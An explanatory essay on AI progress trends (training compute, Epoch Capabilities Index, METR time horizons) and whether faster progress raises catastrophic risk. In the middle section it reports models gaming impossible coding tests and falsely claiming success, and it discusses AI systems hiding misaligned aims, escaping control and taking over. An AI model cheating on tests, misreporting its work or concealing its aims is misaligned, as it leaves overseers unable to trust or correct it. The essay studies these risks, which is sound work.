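# AI progress trends and catastrophic risk: does faster growth in compute and capabilities mean greater danger?

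## What is growing, how fast, and what catastrophe is feared?

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Most of it is done by extrapolating from something that has grown steadily for some years, such as the computing power that goes into the largest AI models. Many of the people who do this work also study catastrophic risk, which is the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control over the future. The inference that faster AI progress means greater danger connects the two subjects, but it is easier to make than to defend. Judging it requires knowing first what is growing and which catastrophes people fear.

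### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which amounts to one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Developers seldom publish the total, so outsiders estimate it. If they know the size of a language model and the amount of text it was trained on, a rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, then by about six. If they know the hardware instead, they multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

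That is close to the largest runs on record. The largest known run trained Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains large public databases on AI computing. If all eight billion people alive each did one multiplication a second, they would need about two billion years to match it.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as of November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. It has doubled every 5.2 months and risen about 10,000-fold over the whole period. A developer who stays on this trend will train a model in late 2029 with 125 times (5 × 5 × 5) the compute of one it trains today. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the annual rate, 4× to 6×, compounds to 64× to 216× over those three years. The most recent part of the trend is the least certain,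 because data on models whose developers keep the details private are sparse after early 2025 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026).

Developers have kept up this pace by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. As a result, training costs grow about 3.5× a year, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys grows about 1.49× a year. The product of the two is about 5.2×, close to the growth in compute.

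Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If this year's methods reach the same performance with a third of the operations that last year's needed, each operation now counts as three. Analysts don't observe effective compute directly, but infer it from how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older one. In its work on the length of training runs, Epoch AI estimates algorithmic progress at 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 6×. Combined with 5× annual growth in training compute, that makes effective compute grow 15× a year, or roughly 3,400× in three years. The two ends of the interval give three-year figures of 1,000× and 27,000×, so growth rates for effective compute are much less certain than counts of operations.

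The annual rates in this table come from Epoch AI. The three-year column and the doubling times for training costs, algorithms and run length are calculated from those rates.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 125× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 43× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 7.6 months | 27× |
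| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 16× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 3.3× |
| Length of training runs | 1.4× | 2.1 years | 2.7× |

The compute used in the largest training runs is growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This can continue only while developers run their chips for longer or use a larger share of the world's chips.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

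Compute is an input, but people who worry about danger care about what a model can do with it. Researchers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. When a benchmark is new and hard, every model scores near zero. A few years later, the best models all score near 100%, and the benchmark can no longer be used to compare them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes how to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which covers a wider range of ability than any single benchmark.

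The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

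Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall in the informative range between 10% and 90%. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the steady rise in the best scores over time is not built into the method.

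The index's scale is arbitrary, so a score of 150 means nothing alone, but a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test. It also reports that, when the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the research group METR measures.

The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Developers reward correct results in training, which teaches these models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Among models without this training, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini then reached 137 in September 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June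 2026.

By November 2026 the record score was 174, according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score would have brought the record to about 168 by then, so the newest models are above the trend. The exact figure can vary by a point or so because the whole scale is re-estimated with every new result. For example, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* entry gives the best score as 173.

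### METR's time horizon

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures AI ability in a unit that is easier to picture, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this unit, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human needs. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and times them. It runs AI agents on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success for any human task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

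METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects several common misreadings of the time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the model's chances on any one task may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human in the comparison is closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, which most paid work lacks.

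METR's first series ran from 2019 to 2025 and showed the best 50% horizon doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time over the whole period is still about seven months (196 days), partly because the oldest models keep their old estimates. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

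A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, one every 131 days by about 7, and one every 89 days by about 17. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of starting date, and also on the choice of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the trend line even though the models had not changed.

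In March 2026 METR also fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The January doubling times are therefore probably a little too short. METR's tasks also can't reliably measure the best models anymore. METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

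### Have AI capabilities accelerated?

Doubling times that are shorter when measured from later starting dates suggest that progress has sped up, but the difference could also be chance, since a few models determine the recent slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) describes a more careful test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a similar index from WeirdML.

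The researchers fitted eight candidate curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which means constant progress. Another used two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Others changed slope at some date, or bent upward by varying amounts, as a quadratic or an exponential does. The steepest was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. Flexible curves nearly always fit past data better than simple ones, so the researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, for instance June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far it missed the scores of the following six months. Then they added one more observation and repeated the test until the data ran out. They also checked that the same curve still performed best when they dropped observations, and when they counted only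 major releases or gave every day equal weight.

A single straight line did not predict best on three of the four measures, which Epoch AI calls strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the pair of lines did best, with reasoning models starting higher and then improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line predicted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, but it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to show a break clearly.

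An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also found a 90% acceleration in the ECI starting in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon starting in October 2024.

All three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore easily reward correct ones. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The test also doesn't establish whether progress will keep accelerating. Several of the curves that keep bending upward predicted almost as well as two straight lines, which describe a single change of pace followed by steady progress. The resulting forecasts are nearly the same over six months but very different over five years.

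AI capabilities began improving faster around 2024, which a forecast based only on training compute would have missed. Epoch's figures show no matching acceleration in training compute, which grew 5× a year throughout the period since 2020. Growth in chip sales fell, from about 6× a year in 2023 to 2.5× since. Capabilities apparently sped up because developers found a new way to train models and began to use more computing power to run them.

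### From trends to timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, ideally expressed as a probability distribution over dates. That level can range from a test score to the replacement of human researchers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), for example, mentions a researcher's model of when AI will be able to do nearly all AI research and development.

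Timelines depend heavily on their assumptions. METR measured a time horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview in March 2026, and reaching one working month, about 167 hours, would take 3.4 more doublings. That would take ten months, until January 2027, if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or nearly 22 months, until January 2028, if it doubles every 196 days. Allowing for a true starting point anywhere between 8.5 and 55 hours widens the range to between five and 28 months.

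This is why careful forecasters give ranges. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, revisits the forecaster's earlier prediction that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of it being under about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of it being over about 40. By February, METR had already estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

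### What could slow the growth of compute

All these extrapolations assume that the underlying growth continues. There are physical and financial reasons to doubt that training compute can keep growing 5× a year.

The first limit on this growth may be the useful length of a training run. A developer who starts a run commits to the chips and methods available at the time. If the run is long enough, a rival who starts a few months later with better chips and methods can finish first. Epoch AI estimates the maximum useful length at about nine months. Run length has been growing 1.4× a year, and on that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from 5× to about 3.6×, and growth over three years from 125× to about 46×, though developers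 could make up the difference by using more chips.

Leading AI developers still have room to add chips by taking a larger share of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's has grown about threefold. If two companies together started with a fifth of the total and grew at OpenAI's rate while the world's growth rate held, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the industry.

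Growth then depends on spending on AI chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up their headroom, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically. Construction adds a further delay, since a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

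Epoch's publications differ in tone about whether compute growth can last. The dashboard describes the growth trends as set to continue through 2030, while the newsletter on compute shares, which describes its estimates as tentative, calls the scaling of compute unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Both can be right for a few years, because a company can keep enlarging its biggest training run while its total compute grows more slowly if it moves chips from serving customers to training. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and researchers would keep improving their algorithms.

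### Which catastrophe?

Forecasting studies usually define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or over 800 million people today. The Second World War killed about 3% of the people then living, well below this threshold. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

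An event can meet one definition without meeting the other. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. AI systems that took lasting control without killing anyone would cause an existential catastrophe. Probabilities for the two are therefore not interchangeable, nor are answers to questions about "AI risk" that don't define the event.

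Writers on the subject describe three main routes to such an outcome.

- **Misuse.** Someone uses AI to create a pathogen, or to attack the computer systems on which a society depends.
- **Loss of control.** AI systems pursue aims that their developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct them or shut them down.
- **Failure of critical systems.** Operators hand power grids, markets or weapons to AI that then fails, and the damage spreads before anyone can step in.

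Developers already treat misuse as a practical problem. Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For this reason, the company sells one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The size of the cyber danger is disputed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Anthropic's effort of more than $100 million to secure critical software, but also the objection that a rival model with similar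 measured skill was released without the same alarm.

METR watches two developments that could lead to loss of control: rogue replication, in which an AI system copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control, and the automation of AI research, which could produce models that people no longer understand. In a late 2025 report, METR rated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step on both. A year later, it estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

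### How trend forecasting grew out of concern about risk

Worry about dangerous AI predates these measurements and prompted much of the work behind them. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. They called for immediate work to address safety and malicious use because AI capabilities might grow quickly.

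Two years later Ajeya Cotra wrote the report that shaped the field, usually known as "biological anchors". Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk and wanted to know how urgent the problem was. In the report, Cotra tried to estimate when someone would be able to afford the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. No one knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used biology for reference points. The low anchor was the computation a brain does in thirty years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it does about 10¹⁵ a second. A very high anchor was the total done by all nervous systems in the history of evolution, perhaps 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra placed several estimates between these two, based on how the training needs of artificial neural networks grow with their size.

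Cotra weighted these anchors, projected how fast algorithms, chip prices and budgets would improve, and calculated the probability for each year that an affordable training run would be large enough. The median was around 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022. Part of the original forecast now looks outdated. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two or three years, whereas Epoch's figure of 3× a year implies a halving in under eight months. The largest training runs have also exceeded the low anchor of 10²⁴ by a factor of several hundred, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

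A forecast of this kind needs data that hardly anyone was collecting in 2020. Jaime Sevilla and collaborators had begun to compile the training compute of notable AI systems, and Epoch AI, founded in 2021, grew out of that effort. In its early papers, Epoch measured what Cotra had had to guess, including the growth of training compute, the price of computing and the pace of algorithmic progress. By 2025 it was raising more than ten million dollars and publishing over a hundred pieces of work a year, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). METR, similarly, started as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had set up to study how to keep AI systems acting as people intend, and became independent in 2023.

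## Why might faster progress make a catastrophe more likely?

The fear of faster progress rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Current trends will carry AI to abilities that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Systems with those abilities are dangerous without adequate safeguards.
3. Those safeguards take calendar time to build, whatever the budget.
4. AI will not speed up safety work as much as it speeds up work on capabilities.

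If all four hold, faster progress means dangerous systems arrive with weaker safeguards. If the first two hold but either of the other two does not, faster progress may bring the danger sooner without increasing it.

### Will the trends reach dangerous abilities?

Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios of AI development. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The trends could break before then, and critics have repeatedly predicted that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, would soon stall. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo replies that developers have overcome every named barrier within a couple of years. The strongest remaining candidate barrier is that models need far more data than people to learn the same thing. Kokotajlo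 thinks this matters less for AI research, where developers can generate huge amounts of data.

That record is a good reason to doubt the next prediction that progress will hit a wall. It gives less support to the predicted dates, since a shortage of chips or money could slow the growth of compute even without a technical barrier, though this would only delay the dangerous abilities.

Another objection accepts that AI will gain these abilities but denies that they will change much. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, suspects on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most people who doubt the existential risk now think this way. Many of them expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all intellectual work, within ten years, but think it will speed up science only modestly or just keep it from slowing down. By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse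 (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, even if developers stop scaling up compute and algorithms improve more slowly.

No one can settle this disagreement until AI replaces researchers on that scale. But misuse requires much less capable AI. Anthropic has had difficulty ruling out that its models could help with novel biological weapons, which suggests that this danger may arrive well before AGI.

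### Would such systems be dangerous without safeguards?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the current way of building AI might be unusually safe. Developers first train models on human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values and makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values. A system that learned from scratch by winning strategy games would lack that understanding. If this is right, there is an advantage to advanced AI arriving early, because a system built in 2027 would probably use the current approach, while one built in 2045 might not. McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that safety research on current methods is more likely to apply to dangerous systems if they arrive soon.

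However, a model may understand what people want and still not do it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch most behaviour of this kind. Kokotajlo worries that a more capable system could recognise that its aims differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to.

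The objection also doesn't address misuse, since someone building a weapon would want an obedient model. Forethought raises the objection but still thinks the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is quite likely lower if AGI comes later.

### Do safeguards need calendar time?

More funding can pay for more researchers, but some work has to happen in sequence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, illustrates this with a toy model in *A note about differential technological development*. In the model, alignment, the work of making an AI system act as people intend, takes 1,000 person-years for the first AGI. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years of sequential work.

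In this model, there is just enough time to finish the four long pieces of work if AGI is 26 years away, but not if it is 24 years away, no matter how many people join. A project that completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but brought AGI two years closer would therefore be a disaster.

The conclusion depends on invented numbers. One commenter on the post objected that its examples of sequential work all come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up when more people work on it, as technology does in wartime. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. A third doubted that anyone needs a complete theory, since rougher methods might keep each generation of AI safe enough to help align the next.

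Whichever of these views is right, some safeguards take calendar time to develop. For example, a treaty to limit AI development would require devices that let each country check what runs in the other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that these devices would take one to two years to develop.

How long alignment takes might depend heavily on who does the research. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did it, but a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, each thinking at 100 times human speed.

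### Will AI speed up safety research too?

This part of the argument is the easiest to dispute, because AI already does useful safety research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on using a weak model to train a stronger one, a problem that resembles people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0% means the strong model performed no better than its weak teacher, and 100% means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers scored 23% after seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But Claude's best method made no statistically significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model.

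In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found training methods that reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without lowering the models' scores on a chosen set of abilities. Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception. Six experienced researchers averaged 20%, though they had at most eight hours each and could not revise their proposals after seeing results.

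This time the approach also worked on a large commercial model. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

These results make it hard to argue that safety research will stay at human speed. But in both experiments a computer could score every attempt, and Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important safety work has no such score. Developers can't put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well the results apply to real use. Capabilities researchers have it easier because they can train a model, run a benchmark and try again.

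Combining many pieces of evidence is also difficult. Suppose that a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that ten papers then each favour "safe" by two to one. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If all ten depend on one shared assumption, they may be worth no more than a single paper, which would leave the chance at 33%. Bowkis and colleagues expect more hidden overlap in research by AI agents, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. They also expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find, because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

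The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the problem as two feedback loops. In one, AI helps build more capable AI. In the other, safe AI strengthens the safeguards, which lets people use more capable AI safely. Carlsmith argues in *AI for AI safety* that the second loop has to outpace the first or help people restrain it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he is fairly hopeful that it can, especially for research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. A reader's comment on that essay points out that capabilities researchers can fail and try again, while a failure of alignment may be permanent.

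The fourth premise therefore looks too strong. AI will probably speed up a large part of safety research, perhaps as much as it speeds up capabilities. But judging whether a particular system is safe enough to release is harder to speed up, and mistakes there do the most harm.

### Earlier arrival and weaker preparation

Faster progress could affect risk in two ways that people often confuse. It moves risk into the near future, because dangerous systems arrive sooner. It may also raise the risk at arrival, because people have had less time to prepare. The total risk is the sum, over every possible arrival date t, of

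P(arrival at t) × P(catastrophe given arrival at t)

News of faster progress makes early dates more likely. The total changes only if the risk at arrival differs between early and late dates.

As a simple example, suppose dangerous AI arrives in either 2030 or 2045, and any catastrophe follows within five years. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it arrives in 2030 and 12% if it arrives in 2045, after 15 more years of preparation. If early arrival has a 25% chance, the total risk is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 12% = 14%. If that chance rises to 75%, the total risk becomes 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 12% = 18%.

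If the extra years of preparation achieve nothing, the risk is 15% at both dates. The total risk then stays at 15% no matter how likely early arrival is, but the risk of a catastrophe by 2035 triples.

| | Early arrival has a 25% chance | Early arrival has a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk is 20% in 2030 and 12% in 2045** | | |
| Total risk | 14% | 18% |
| Risk by 2035 | 5% | 15% |
| **Risk is 15% at both dates** | | |
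| Total risk | 15% | 15% |
| Risk by 2035 | 3.75% | 11.25% |

Someone who hears of faster progress can therefore be right to raise their estimate of the risk over the next decade, even if they think more preparation would not have helped. They should raise their estimate of the total risk only if they think early arrival is more dangerous, and usually by a smaller amount. In the first case above, the risk by 2035 rises by ten percentage points and the total risk by four.

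### One forecaster's figures

In September 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland asked readers of two online forums how their estimates of existential risk depended on when AGI arrived. Lifland knew of no survey that had asked this, although many had asked about the risk or the date. elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about 50%, and divided the other 50% according to how humanity might succeed:

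- **10%:** alignment turns out not to be very hard, and common-sense safety efforts are enough.
- **20%:** researchers solve it mostly through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AIs.
- **20%:** hard technical work succeeds with the help of a coordinated slowdown, which gives researchers time with systems that are useful to study but not yet able to cause a catastrophe.

Lifland thought the arrival date would hardly matter if alignment was easy, and would matter most if success depended mainly on technical work. Lifland was unsure how a later date would affect a coordinated slowdown, because more time would probably bring more warnings, but the developers in the lead by then might not care about alignment at all. Lifland used these intuitions to derive a rough risk for each period. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

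| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival in this period | Risk given arrival in this period | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **50.45%** |

If Lifland had become certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, and had changed nothing else, the estimated total risk would have risen from about 50% to 60%. The estimated risk from AGI arriving by 2030 would have risen from about 5% to 60%. This drastic change in timelines would have affected Lifland's forecast of when a catastrophe would happen much more than whether one would.

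A commenter in Lifland's thread pointed out that a later arrival of AGI is not always safer. If AGI arrives in 2042 because it is hard to build, people will have had time to prepare. But it might also arrive in 2042 because an accident led governments to ban it for 15 years, until North Korea built it. By then computing power would be much cheaper, and abilities could jump quickly. The risk for any date is an average over the different reasons AGI might arrive then, so the gap between Lifland's early and late figures doesn't measure how much a deliberate delay would reduce the risk.

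### What would people do with more time?

Greenblatt's estimates vary far more than Lifland's, which range from 45% to 65%. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of extensive safety work, and at 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. These scenarios differ in political will as well as time, so time alone can't explain the gap, and extra years probably help only if people use them for safety work.

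Faster progress leaves less time to learn from warnings. A limited accident, or proof that a model has deceived its developers, could persuade governments to act before anyone builds a system that cannot be controlled. But if abilities grow fast enough, that system may arrive within months of the first warning, before people have agreed on what went wrong.

Developers also need time to correct their mistakes. Kokotajlo expects that on the way to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything), they will have to stop several times, reassess, and perhaps repeat a training run with a different design. Safety measures can also take time. For example, an alignment method that needs more computation may make a training run longer. Kokotajlo therefore thinks nobody could build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

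Governments and other institutions react more slowly than companies. Forethought compares a scenario in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by 2035. In the earlier case, few governments have adopted AI widely, the United States has made no major public investment in AI safety research, and no binding international agreement exists. In the later case, officials and companies have had most of a decade to get used to AI as capable as today's. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare".

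Competition makes it harder to slow down. A developer that pauses to fix a problem may lose its lead, and a government that slows its own companies may fear that a rival country will overtake them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario therefore has the United States and China slow down together, under an agreement that each can verify, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Even if that happened, Kokotajlo would put the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15%.

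Races between AI companies also make it harder to infer danger from speed, because they cause both fast progress and poor safeguards. If a chip shortage slowed the companies, they might still neglect safety, and the slower progress would then be less reassuring than it looked.

### The approach and the transition

Trends in compute and benchmark scores show how soon AI will reach dangerous abilities, but many writers are more afraid that AI will go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers usually call the speed of this transition "takeoff speed". *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* places most of the existential risk around an explosive takeoff, partly because aligning systems of up to about human ability now looks more achievable.

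Cotra thinks that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different views about takeoff speed. Suppose AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists by 2028. On the fast view, AI then improves itself to an unfathomable level within months, and soon afterwards creates technology that would have taken humans centuries. On the slow view, the same change takes years, because AI must also automate physical work such as making chips. If the transition is fast, a country with a six-month lead in AI might gain weapons centuries ahead of its rivals' and the power to impose its will on everyone else. An AI system with the wrong aims would have the same advantage over humanity.

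A fast transition also weakens some of the best safeguards. Developers hope to use weaker models that they trust to monitor and train stronger ones, but this works less well when each new model is far more capable than the last. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but can't yet overpower humanity. Developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit.

Suppose this zone covers a hundredfold increase in effective compute. At the recent rate of 15× a year, developers would cross it in about 20 months. If AI research sped up progress tenfold, they would cross it in about two months. Reaching the zone three years later would not change how long the crossing takes at either rate.

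How soon AGI arrives and how fast the transition goes are probably linked. Forethought expects a slower transition if AGI comes later. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. Software improvements take effect fastest and are probably the easiest to automate, so an early takeoff is more likely to rely on them. Also, if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AGI will arrive later and progress after it will be slower.

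Faster progress doesn't necessarily make a catastrophe more likely, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to slow the transition so that institutions have longer to react, and one method they suggest is to begin it sooner. If developers improve their algorithms now, there will be fewer quick software gains left when AI takes over the research, and a shortage of computing power will limit progress earlier, which would slow the transition. A commenter called this idea "terrible and reckless", because nobody knows exactly how capable AI must be before it can start to improve itself. Developers who tried to begin the transition early might therefore fail to make it gradual.

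## Could faster progress make a catastrophe less likely?

AI is the main danger in the arguments for slower progress, but humanity also faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats. A safe and very capable AI could reduce those threats, so each year without one is another year of exposure to them.

### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition, so it builds up with time. For example, nuclear war is far more likely over fifty years than over one. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and doesn't build up while people wait. Delaying superintelligence therefore adds to the state risks but may reduce the step risk, if people use the time to prepare.

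McAleese quantifies this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starting by guessing that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment work lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Under these assumptions, delaying superintelligence by a year is worthwhile unless other existential risks, which a safe superintelligence could remove, exceed about 1% a year.

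McAleese takes the estimates for those other risks from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The last column below shows Ord's estimates spread evenly over the century.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Chance per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
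| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Everything except AI | about 1 in 11 | 0.09% |

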